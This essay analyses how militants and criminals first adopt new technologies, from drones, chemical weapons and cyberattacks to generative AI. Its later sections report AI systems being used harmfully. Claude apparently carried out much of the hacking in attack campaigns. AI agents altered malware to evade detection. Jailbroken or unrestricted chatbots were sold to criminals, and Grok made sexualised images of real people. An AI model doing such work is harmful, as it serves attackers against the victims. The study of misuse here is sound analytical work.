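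Mexican cartels' first drone attacks came too early for the war in Ukraine to explain them. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026) summarises a study by Haugstvedt that documents 44 incidents from 2017 to 2024, including 18 by the Jalisco New Generation Cartel and 14 by La Familia Michoacana. Most took place in Michoacán and Guerrero, where the cartels fight over drug production and smuggling routes. Haugstvedt thinks the cartels use drones to coerce people, much like a small bombing campaign. HSToday's *New Research Compares How Terrorist Groups and Cartels Are Using Drones* describes a separate comparison that also suggests this, finding that cartels' drone attacks hit civilians more often than terrorists' did but were less deadly. Haugstvedt's data end in 2024, so they can't show whether a new surge began in Mexico in 2025.

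So far, the forecasters have been right that a burst of drone use was coming, most clearly in Mali. They expected groups to learn by imitation, but the best-documented case depended on instructors. The new theatres still account for a small share of attacks. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) puts more than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state groups in the Middle East and North Africa.

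### From watching to attacking

Dass noticed that most groups use drones to film and scout before they attack with them, so he treats filming and scouting as a possible warning of attacks. The dates below, mainly from Dass and from Chávez and Swed, give some idea of how early that warning would come.

| Group | First recorded filming or scouting | First recorded armed use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
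| Hezbollah | 2004 | 2006 | About 2 years |
| Islamic State | 2013 | 2016 | About 3 years |
| Al-Shabaab, Somalia | January 2020 | None by October 2025 | Over 5 years |
| Islamic State Mozambique | May 2020 | None by October 2025 | Over 5 years |
| ISWAP | 2020 | December 2024 | About 4 years |
| Islamic State Sahel | August 2022 | May 2025 | Nearly 3 years |
| Al-Qaeda in Yemen | Mid-2023 | Mid-2023 | None |

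Four of the seven groups took between two and four years to attack with drones. Two had still not done so after five years. One of those two, al-Shabaab, had been recruiting engineers and trying to buy better drones. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen gave no warning, because it used its drones to drop munitions from the start. It got them with the help of the Houthis, who already knew how to fight with drones.

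The table has too few cases to give a reliable average, and a group that scouts unnoticed for a year will appear to have moved faster than it did. Still, the Yemeni case suggests that the warning is likely to fail when a group has a willing instructor, because the group can then skip the visible period of learning that a self-taught group goes through.

### What 998 armed groups reveal

Case histories like these can't show what makes a group adopt drones, because they mostly cover groups that did. Chávez and Swed therefore assembled data on 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019, more than four times as many as in Horowitz's study of suicide bombing, and tested statistically which traits were associated with adopting drones. Earlier writing had suggested that drone users were almost all jihadist groups that held territory in the Middle East and were sponsored by Iran.

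Iranian sponsorship mattered, but ties to other armed groups were the strongest predictor of whether a group had a drone programme. Groups that attacked more intensively and groups involved in the drug trade were also more likely to pursue drones.

A strong predictor can still be a poor way to identify adopters when adoption is rare. The 2020 dataset of drone users contained 40 groups. It is separate from the set of 998 groups, but if a similar number of the 998 adopted drones, the adoption rate was only about 4 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of the 998 had close ties to other groups and were five times as likely to adopt as the rest. About 22 of the 200 would have flown drones, as would about 18 of the other 798. An analyst who watched only the well-connected groups would be watching about 178 that never adopted and would miss nearly half of those that did.

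The direction of causation is also uncertain. A group that can fly drones is a more attractive ally, so having drones may lead to ties with other groups. Drones make attacks easier, which could explain why groups that use them attack more. Iran may prefer to sponsor groups that have already shown some technical skill. Researchers would need to know whether the drones or these other traits came first.

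The African cases are useful because their dates are known. Dass thinks that Hussein Ghulam, an FLA officer with links to its drone operations, probably strengthened JNIM's drone work when he changed sides in mid-2024, and JNIM's drone activity increased afterwards. But JNIM's armed drone attacks had started in September 2023, so his arrival can't explain the first of them. ISWAP was also already experimenting with drones when its trainers arrived. Specialists from the Lake Chad area later helped Islamic State's Sahel branch, which attacked the airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger, in January 2026, reportedly using drones for surveillance. In each case the group became more capable after the tie formed, though JNIM and ISWAP had already made their first attempts by then. This supports a causal role for ties, but mainly in moving groups from first use to routine use.

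Missing data could produce a similar pattern even without a causal link. The project described in *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology* (Swed 2019) collects its information on drone use from open sources, such as press reports. Journalists and intelligence agencies pay more attention to groups with famous allies, so they are more likely to notice those groups' drones. A group that attacks every week also gives witnesses more chances to see one. An obscure militia that flies a camera drone twice a year may never enter the data. This bias would make ties and frequent attacks look like better predictors of drone use than they are.

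An analysis also has to account for when each group was active. A group that dissolved in 2005 could not have bought a good consumer drone. If the analysis counts it as a non-adopter, traits common among newer groups will seem to encourage adoption. Gilli and Gilli raised much the same objection to Horowitz's work on suicide bombing.

Exposure to enemy drones may also influence adoption, as it did for Hezbollah. CNAS recorded an average of about two transfers of military drones to Africa a year between 1995 and 2019, and nearly 13 a year from 2020 to September 2023. African militants began flying drones at about the time those deliveries increased. Ibrahim Yahaya Ibrahim of the International Crisis Group suggested to Dass that groups under attack from government drones may have taken up the technology to strike back. But drone prices were falling over the same years, so the timing alone proves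 little.

Even with these doubts, the study helps correct explanations based on price. By 2019 nearly every armed group in the world could afford a camera drone. If roughly 4 percent of them had a recorded drone programme, being able to buy one was far from enough. In *Drone usage by militant groups*, Rossiter started from the same variation between groups and asked whether officials and the press were right to be alarmed by militant drones.

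### No-fly zones and jammers

DJI, the Chinese company that made Islamic State's favourite drone, tried to stop the group from using it. By April 2017 it had marked much of Iraq and Syria, including Mosul, as no-fly zones. These zones were enforced by a geofence, which is a map inside the drone's software. The software compares the drone's satellite position with the map and stops the drone from flying in a forbidden area.

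But the new limits applied to drones DJI had already sold only if their owners updated the software. Within a few months, hobbyists were sharing programs that removed DJI's restrictions, and a Russian firm was selling one. Most people who used these programs were probably ordinary pilots annoyed by limits near their homes, but the same programs would have worked in Mosul. The zones also applied to everyone inside them, including Iraqi soldiers and journalists who flew the same models.

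It is hard to say whether the geofence achieved anything. Islamic State's drone attacks peaked that spring and then declined, but in the same months the group was losing Mosul, along with its workshops, and American forces were jamming its drones. A geofence may well stop a careless or unskilled user, and it costs little to add, but it can't have been much more than a nuisance to an organisation with engineers and a purchasing network. In January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States and began showing pilots warnings instead.

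Armies and police have bought a great deal of counter-drone equipment, which jams the link between drone and pilot, feeds the drone a false position, or shoots it down. Ukraine stopped 91 percent of the 188 long-range drones that Russia launched on 26 November 2024, shooting down 76 and diverting 95 by falsifying their satellite coordinates. But few governments have anything like Ukraine's defences or experience. Israel's Iron Dome, though successful against rockets, was ineffective against small drones when Chávez and Swed examined it in 2020. The fibre-optic drones now in Mali also make radio jamming, the cheapest defence, far less useful.

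Outside a war, defenders also have to find the rare hostile drone among many harmless ones. American football stadiums recorded 67 drones in their restricted airspace in the 2018 season and 2,845 in 2023. Better tracking accounts for part of the increase, and nearly all the pilots were presumably fans or careless people. As of early 2025, local police in the United States, who would usually arrive first, had no legal power to bring a drone down.

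ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026) describes armed groups that adopt new technology faster than the military can build defences. The government has promised a $1.9 billion counter-drone shield, but in mid-November 2026, with armed groups attacking about every 20 hours, The Rio Times reported that nobody had yet signed a contract for it. These groups are late adopters compared with Islamic State but early ones compared with the army they are fighting.

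## What pattern remains once the failures are counted?

No single type of actor was the first to misuse all five technologies. The table shows the first recorded misuser of each and counts the lags from the product in the first column. Routine use often came from a different actor, named in brackets.

| Technology and starting date | First recorded misuser | First use | Lag to first use | Lag to routine use | Main driver |
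|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio: ship sets, about 1900 | Irish rebels | 1916 | About 16 years | About 25 years (rum-runners) | Censorship, then profit |
| Computer networks: public bulletin boards, 1978 | American white supremacists | 1984 | 6 years | About 7 years (the same movement) | Exclusion |
| Encryption: PGP, 1991 | Ramzi Yousef and Aum Shinrikyo | By 1995 | At most 4 years | 16 to 24 years (jihadists) | Secrecy |
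| Cryptocurrency: bitcoin, 2009 | Drug dealers on Silk Road | 2011 | 2 years | Under 3 years (drug dealers) | Profit |
| Consumer drones: DJI Phantom, 2013 | Islamic State | 2013 | Under a year | About 4 years (Islamic State, armed use) | Military need |

The lag to first use shrinks with every row, but much of that trend comes from the choice of starting dates, so it is weak evidence that militants and criminals are getting faster. A ship's radio in 1900 was professional equipment, and smugglers took up the first small transmitters within a few years. Hezbollah flew a drone nine years before the Phantom went on sale, so counting from the Phantom's release would make the lag for drones negative. The lags to routine use don't fall steadily.

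### Chemical and biological weapons

A more serious problem is that all five technologies are in the table because somebody adopted them. Writers on militant innovation naturally pick such cases, but a list of adopted technologies can't show how often violent groups ignore a technology or fail with it. To learn that, we need to study technologies that governments feared but militants barely used.

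Few non-state groups have tried as hard to make biological weapons as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly released material in and around Tokyo, apparently without making anyone ill. One member reportedly fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of disease afterwards.

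Much of this detail comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. The programme most likely failed at the first step, because the cult never obtained a dangerous organism. Leitenberg agrees in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (2018), and adds that the programme's staff weren't competent. Bleek thinks that even with a dangerous organism, the cult would have struggled to produce it, keep its own members safe and disperse it.

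A long series of steps is such an obstacle because every step has to succeed. If a project has to get five things right and has a 50 percent chance at each, it succeeds about 3 percent of the time. Solving one of the five problems completely raises that only to about 6 percent. The maker of a consumer drone has already solved most of the equivalent problems for its customers.

Aum did better with chemical weapons than with biological ones. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig's explanation that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, while trained people can do the chemistry from instructions. Aum's nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Timothy McVeigh killed far more people, 168, with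 a truck bomb in Oklahoma City a month later. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Al-Qaeda's biological programme in Afghanistan failed at recruitment and supply. Leitenberg writes that the group gave the work to an unqualified former army medical technician. It also paid a microbiologist with a doctorate to buy equipment and obtain a dangerous organism, but he failed too. The group then lost its Afghan base in late 2001. Its chemical work there amounted to killing caged animals, which Leitenberg does not count as chemical warfare, yet hundreds of articles and reports described it. Dramatic failures can therefore also distort the record by making a programme look more advanced than it was.

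Islamic State offers the most useful comparison, because it had chemical weapons and consumer drones at the same time and in the same territory. In 2015 it became the first non-state group to produce a chemical warfare agent, mustard gas, since Aum more than 20 years earlier. It held Mosul, had plenty of money and apparently relied on one capable French recruit. But the gas was of poor quality, and the group produced little of it. A private tally lists 76 chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria up to October 2017, only 17 of them with mustard gas, and Leitenberg suspects that even these numbers are inflated. Reported casualties were very low. At its peak, the group carried out roughly as many armed drone attacks in a month as the tally lists chemical attacks in total.

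Islamic State had the same money, territory and willingness to kill in both cases, so the difference probably lies in the weapons. The drones arrived nearly ready to use, while the group had to make the gas itself.

The biological attack that did kill people came from outside the militant groups. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax to American senators and news organisations, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a researcher at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If that is right, he already had the skills and material that Aum and al-Qaeda lacked.

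Leitenberg judges the threat from all such weapons to be very low. Bleek is more worried, because he blames Aum's failure as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task, and a later group might bungle less. Islamic State's record supports Leitenberg's view, since it was a much more capable organisation than Aum and also achieved little. But that record is with chemical weapons, so it can't settle the disagreement about biological ones.

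### The missing cyberattacks

In 2009 President Obama warned that al-Qaeda and other terrorist groups wanted to launch a cyberattack on the United States. Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack, one that wrecks equipment or hurts people, to a terrorist organisation. *Cyber Capabilities of Terrorist Organizations* divides what groups can do online into enabling, disruptive and destructive activity, and finds that they mainly stick to enabling activity, such as encrypted communication. Unlike Aum, most of them seem to have stopped short of a serious attempt.

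Jacobsen (2022), in *Cyberterrorism*, gives four reasons for the absence of cyberterrorism so far. Destructive cyberattacks are harder than bombings and less certain to do harm. They rarely produce spectacular pictures. Hackers enjoy solving technical puzzles, whereas terrorists tend to imitate other violent people. Finally, would-be cyberterrorists struggle to trust each other enough online to work together. He therefore expects any future cyberterrorist to resemble the Unabomber, the American recluse who mailed bombs for 17 years.

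Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because ransomware gangs regularly disrupt hospitals and companies, which is frightening enough. The lack of pictures is a more persuasive explanation, at least for groups that attack to be seen. Jacobsen's claims about hackers' temperament and online trust look weaker than they did in 2022, because hackers and violent people are evidently able to meet. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) describes the Com, a loose online network in which some groups carry out ransomware attacks and others commit stabbings, arson and murder. Canada listed one group linked to it, called 764, as a terrorist organisation in December 2025.

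A possible exception comes from the United Arab Emirates, which said in February 2026 that it had stopped terrorist cyberattacks on its infrastructure, including some that used AI to develop hacking tools (Arab News, *UAE thwarts terrorist cyberattacks targeting vital sectors*, 2026). The government described attempts to break into networks, deploy ransomware and trick people into giving up access. Even if its account is accurate, these were foiled attempts at disruption rather than a destructive attack.

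### Most groups are late, but someone is early

The disagreement between writers who call militants early adopters and those who say most of them follow largely disappears once we count the groups. Chávez and Swed (2024), in *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, studied 998 armed groups. Suppose that each has a 1 percent chance of adopting a new tool in a given year, and that no group's decision affects another's. The chance that none of them adopts it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 998 times, so the chance that at least one does is

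1 − 0.99^998 ≈ 0.99996,

or over 99.99 percent. About ten groups would adopt the tool in the first year. The average wait for any particular group would be 100 years, far longer than most groups last.

| Chance per group per year | At least one of 998 adopts within a year | At least one adopts within five years | Groups still without it after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.99% | Practically certain | 95% |
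| 0.1% | 63% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 39% | 99.95% |

In the middle row, 99.5 percent of violent groups do not adopt the tool, but an early adopter is still almost certain to appear within five years.

Fewer than 998 groups were active in any single year, because the data cover 1995 to 2019 and many groups had dissolved before others formed. If 300 groups are active and each has a 1 percent chance of adopting in a given year, the chance that at least one adopts is 95 percent. If each has a 0.1 percent chance, it is 26 percent.

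Even fewer groups go from a first attempt to routine use. CREST cites Haugstvedt's count of 18 militant actors connected to more than five drone attacks each between 2013 and 2023. If all 18 were among the 998 groups, fewer than 2 percent of those groups had reached that level of use a decade after the Phantom's release.

By the same arithmetic, the absence of destructive cyberterrorism is only weak reassurance. It rules out a high attack rate, but it can't distinguish a very low rate from zero. Suppose the 998 groups lasted five years each on average, which gives about 5,000 years of group activity without an attack. If the true chance of an attack were 0.06 percent per group per year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. With 300 groups active, that rate would mean a 16 or 17 percent chance of a first attack each year.

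### When groups don't decide separately

These calculations wrongly assume that groups adopt technologies independently. Groups train one another, share suppliers and copy their allies. *Militant Group Alliances and Rivalries* (Blair, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2021) records relationships between each pair of groups in each year, from operational alliances to open conflict.

In an extreme case, the 998 groups would form 50 alliances of about 20, and all the members of an alliance would adopt a tool together or not at all. If each alliance had a 1 percent chance of adopting each year, the yearly chance of at least one adopter would fall from over 99.99 percent to about 40 percent. The average would still be about ten adopters a year, but most years would have none and the rest would have about 20 or more. Real alliances are much looser than this, so the actual chance lies between those two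 percentages.

Differences between groups don't have this effect on their own. If ten groups were certain to adopt and the other 988 never would, the average chance would still be about 1 percent, and an early adopter would be guaranteed. The calculation goes wrong when one group's choice changes another's, or when something affects many groups at once, such as a price cut or a war. Shared wars and instructors probably both contribute to the concentration of drone attacks that Horsey and colleagues describe in the Middle East and North Africa.

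These ties make the date of first use harder to predict but make first use more informative once it happens. Because the groups aren't independent, one group's success should raise our estimate of how likely its allies in particular are to follow.

### Which regularities survive?

Terrorist groups' tendency to adopt new communication technology before new weapons holds up best. About half of the groups on the US terrorist list had websites five years after easy-to-use web browsers appeared, and no weapon in this history spread nearly as fast. A group risks very little by making a video that fails, compared with a failed attack in which it can lose its members.

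Europe shows the same tendency. Europol counted 45 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, including 15 stabbings, 11 bombings and 7 arson attacks. It lists no drone attacks, though it gives no method for four of the 45. Terrorists and violent extremists did regularly feature drones in their propaganda. The Council of Europe found in August 2025 that terrorists in or targeting Europe had not yet adopted drones. It points out that most of them act alone or in small cells, and that drones are expensive and unreliable compared with their usual methods. Buying parts or practising might also alert the police.

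The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen used its drones to drop munitions from the start, with help from the Houthis. Algeria's FLN began broadcasting 36 years after the start of public radio.

Violent groups also tend to use consumer products before specialist ones. The failures support this, since Aum, al-Qaeda and Islamic State all struggled with weapons they had to make themselves. Hezbollah is the main counterexample, because it was flying Iranian drones before good consumer models existed. HSToday reports that Iran-backed groups have progressed furthest with the technology. Leitenberg describes a criminal case in which a gang murdered a businessman with an advanced nerve agent, illegally supplied by a former Soviet weapons chemist. In both cases a state had already done the difficult work. Aum's nerve agent is a harder exception to explain, because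 the cult made it without a sponsor.

The claim that technologies spread through contacts holds in a narrower form. Contacts help a group turn its first attempts into routine use, but they aren't necessary. Chávez and Swed call Islamic State's drone programme "entirely grassroots", and it was perhaps the most intensive that any violent non-state actor had run. More recently, according to the Council of Europe, instructions from an online subculture have driven terrorists' use of 3D-printed weapons in Europe. A reader of those instructions needn't know anyone in the subculture, so he wouldn't appear on a map of alliances.

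The weakest of the four ideas is that people who are seeking profit or have been excluded adopt before people with a cause. Many excluded people, such as white supremacists, also have a cause, so the two motives are hard to tell apart. Criminals came first when the tool itself made or moved money, and profit predicts the early users of cryptocurrency and smugglers' radio. It does not predict the early users of encryption, which Yousef and Aum used before most mafias did, or of armed drones, which Islamic State was using before the first Mexican cartel attack in Haugstvedt's data.

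## Who misused generative AI first?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Its first recorded misusers were hobbyists who made fake pornography in 2017. Fraudsters followed in 2019 and state propagandists in 2020. Producers of child abuse imagery first appeared in the public record in 2023, and state hackers in 2024. Criminals with little skill tried chatbots within months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but the best available evidence suggests they had gained little by mid-2026.

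These dates are less reliable than the dates for drones, because AI misuse leaves no wreckage and each observer sees only part of it. An AI company can see what customers ask its model to do, but not what they do with a rival's model or what anyone does with an open-weight model on their own computer. A charity that removes abuse imagery counts only what its analysts find. Researchers who study criminal forums see what people say about their crimes, which may differ a good deal from what they do.

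### Fake pornography

In late 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which he had put the faces of famous actresses on other women's bodies. He made them with a tool he had built from free machine-learning software. In January 2018 another user released an app that needed no programming, and Reddit banned the deepfakes forum a month later. The word "deepfake" now means any realistic AI fake of a real person's face or voice. By September 2019 the security firm Deeptrace had counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 percent of them pornographic.

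Militants and smugglers mostly waited for a product they could buy, whereas the first maker of deepfakes started shortly before the app was released. His adoption lag, counted from that release, is therefore slightly negative. He also seems to have been motivated by enthusiasm rather than money.

A trade in such images developed later. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of criminal forums, quote a seller who offered in spring 2023 to make any woman nude for $1 a picture. They argue that this trade shows safeguards had some effect, since customers were paying for something that mainstream image generators made difficult, and they suggest tracking the price over time to measure how well safeguards work. In early 2026, users of Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, did not have to pay a seller even that dollar, because Grok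 made sexualised images of real people with very few restrictions.

### Cloned voices

In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm transferred €220,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, concluded that the criminals had used AI to imitate the voice. This is the first widely reported fraud of its kind, though earlier ones may have gone unrecognised. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a video call in which the colleagues on screen were deepfakes.

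Two spectacular thefts are too few to show that the method had become routine. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) provides better evidence. It describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to make its existing work faster and less prone to error. David Wells, a security consultant, found in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025) that organised criminals had taken up generative AI faster than terrorists, and that it had made several types of fraud considerably easier.

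The evidence from the forums is more mixed. Hughes and colleagues quote a romance scammer who by early 2025 was answering messages in a cloned voice and, when a victim asked for proof, appearing on video calls with a fake face. But forum users who discussed deepfakes in company fraud were mostly speculating about news stories, and the researchers suspect that more professional groups do this work out of sight. Some romance scammers also complained that AI was hurting their business, because lonely people could now talk to a chatbot instead and those who still answered strangers' messages had become more suspicious.

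### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and works to remove child sexual abuse imagery, began monitoring AI in early 2023, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, had been released about half a year earlier. Hughes and colleagues cite research that found abuse communities retraining such models for their own purposes.

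How fast the problem appears to be growing depends heavily on what one counts. The figures below come from three of the charity's releases, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) and *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

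| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos | 13 | 3,440 | About 265 times as many |
| AI images and videos together | About 7,000 (implied by the 14% rise) | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Reports containing AI imagery | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| Confirmed reports of all kinds | 291,730 | 312,030 | Up 7% |

If the combined total rose by only 14 percent while videos went from 13 to 3,440, still images must have fallen by about a third. Offenders may have moved to video as the software improved. The counts can also jump when analysts find one large collection, because a single report may contain thousands of images.

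AI imagery appeared in about one in 640 of the 2025 reports, so by this measure it was still a small part of the problem. The true share is probably higher, and the undercount may grow, because analysts can count only the images they recognize as AI-made.

Still images then increased sharply. The charity found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The 40% in the headline understates the change because it compares six months with twelve, and the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. Children are also reporting more fakes. British children who believed that someone had faked a sexual image of them made 420 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of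 those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

### State influence operations

In September 2020 Facebook removed accounts promoting Peace Data, a fake news site run by people linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The site's made-up editors had computer-generated faces, but freelance journalists who didn't know whom they were working for wrote many of its articles. State propagandists came before the producers of child abuse imagery if generated faces count as generative AI, but slightly after them if only chatbots count, since OpenAI published its first report on such operations in 2024.

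OpenAI has since found many more cases. Its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for families' electricity bills. OpenAI's August 2026 report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, exposed a fake research institute that claimed to be in Israel and published an index of "sovereignty" flattering to Russia. The campaign seems to have reached relatively few people.

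A Russian operation in Latin America had more impact. In October 2026 OpenAI rated it Category 5 on a six-level impact scale, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators had set up a research centre and hired local people, apparently without telling them about the Russian connection.

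The operators used ChatGPT surprisingly little for persuasion and mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to forge some "leaked" documents, but much of what the centre published was the employees' own research, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The most successful operation OpenAI had found therefore worked much as Peace Data had six years earlier, with false identities and unwitting writers. OpenAI also learned about some of the operation's successes from the operators' internal reports, and the operators had a reason to exaggerate to their superiors.

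Google Threat Intelligence Group reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. In its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), the group described propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia using AI for research, writing and translation, but judged that none of this had given them a breakthrough capability. Such use was routine by then, but there is little sign that it was effective.

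### State hackers and their imitators

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used AI for research, translation and help with code, and Microsoft had seen no significant attack that depended on it. The groups must have started before the announcement, which came about 15 months after ChatGPT's launch.

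Attackers used AI more ambitiously in 2025. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that they were no longer using it only to save time and were deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. The same month, Anthropic described a probably state-sponsored campaign in which its model Claude carried out much of the hacking.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. In one case, Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole designs from makers of drone parts. When security software detected their malware, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, altered it until it was no longer detected. In another case,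 one of the people suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, took login data covering more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic also caught a group of Chinese undergraduates developing ways to exploit software flaws.

Anthropic concluded that AI had closed the gap in labour and tools between states and lone operators. Google issued a similar warning in September 2026, which Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that attacks using AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold".

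These conclusions depend on estimates of uplift, which is how much more harm an actor can do with a tool than with other available means. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. That is sensible, but nobody can repeat the same attack without AI, so the size of the uplift is a matter of judgement. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before it had AI agents. Anthropic also says that it chose the most notable and novel cases, which aren't typical of misuse. Two months earlier, Microsoft had described the method behind one of the Russian group's thefts, which supports that part of the account but not any particular estimate of what AI contributed.

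States were probably not the first to let AI run an attack, either. In August 2025, three months before it described the state campaign, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. A criminal group also seems to have been behind the first zero-day exploit developed with AI that Google knows of. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) The group planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack. Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained textbook explanations and an invented severity score.

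### What criminals say to each other

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has an archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. Hughes and colleagues searched it for words such as "GPT" and "Claude" and collected 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and analysed about 3,200 closely. One researcher read more than 20,000 others. They later examined a smaller sample that ran to July 2026.

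Researchers found much interest in AI on the forums but little change in how people committed crimes. Novices gained little from AI coding tools, because forums already offered ready-made scripts that worked better. Experienced programmers used chatbots in place of search engines and reference sheets. In the threads up to the end of 2025, the researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability.

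Sellers began offering chatbots without safeguards in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch. The products attracted plenty of press coverage and many requests for free access, but hardly any reports of success. People claiming to have developed one of them admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Other users tried jailbreaks, which get an ordinary model to ignore its safeguards. By late 2024 they were complaining that these usually stopped working within a week. Some switched to open-weight models, which no company could update to stop them, but found them slower and less capable.

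AI was most useful to people who already made money from high-volume schemes, such as spam websites, social media bots and fake dating profiles. Many of these schemes earned only a few hundred dollars a week. From January 2026, forum members adopted Claude for ordinary programming on a large scale, much as legitimate businesses did. Novices still complained that they couldn't get it to produce anything useful, and several people announced a finished product but couldn't make money from it.

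By contrast, Anthropic concluded from 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 that the most dangerous users no longer stood out for their technical skill but for how well they orchestrated AI's work. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) notes that 67.3 percent of the accounts, or about 560, had used AI to write malware or other offensive tools. In August 2025, Anthropic also described a British ransomware seller who appeared unable to write the software without Claude.

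The two sets of findings are compatible if a small number of people have gained a lot and most have gained little. Anthropic selected the 832 accounts because they had misused Claude for hacking, so they can't show how common such gains are among criminals. The forum study gives a better picture of ordinary offenders, but it covers only forums that anyone can join. Skilled groups mostly work in private, and someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret.

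Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were transforming cybercrime, people would be selling tools and guides for it on the forums, as happened with earlier methods. The argument is reasonable but probably weaker for AI than for older tools, because a technology can spread widely among criminals without creating its own criminal market. A criminal who wants an AI agent can subscribe to one from an ordinary company, and forum members often gave that advice to people who asked for specialised tools.

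### Twice as many flaws

AI's ability to find software flaws is much better documented than the harm criminals have done with AI. By mid-November, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

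The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady while the total number of flaws doubled, so the number exploited also doubled, from roughly 700 (1.4 percent of 50,000) to 1,400 (1.4 percent of 100,000). If AI had mainly uncovered obscure flaws that no attacker wanted, the share should have fallen. The 2026 figure may also rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws that became public in the autumn.

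However, the doubling doesn't show that attackers are using AI. Many of the people looking for flaws want to fix them, and once a flaw is public, criminals can exploit it by older methods. The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the damage, since one flaw in a widely used program can matter more than a hundred in programs few people run. Anthropic's September 2026 cases can't show what the newest models would add, because none of the attacks used the company's most capable hacking model, whose release it had restricted.

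### Profit, capacity and exclusion

The table compares the order of arrival with the three explanations for early adoption that make the clearest predictions about AI.

| Actor | First public record | What they used AI for | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of sexual deepfakes | Late 2017 | Putting actresses' faces in pornography | None of the three |
| Fraudsters | March 2019 | Imitating an executive's voice | Profit |
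| State propagandists | September 2020 | Faces for fake editors | Capacity, weakly |
| Producers of child abuse imagery | Early 2023 | Generating illegal images | Exclusion, in part |
| Criminals with little skill | Early 2023 | Chatbots without safeguards | Profit for first use; capacity for the lack of results |
| State hackers | February 2024 | Research, translation and coding | Capacity |

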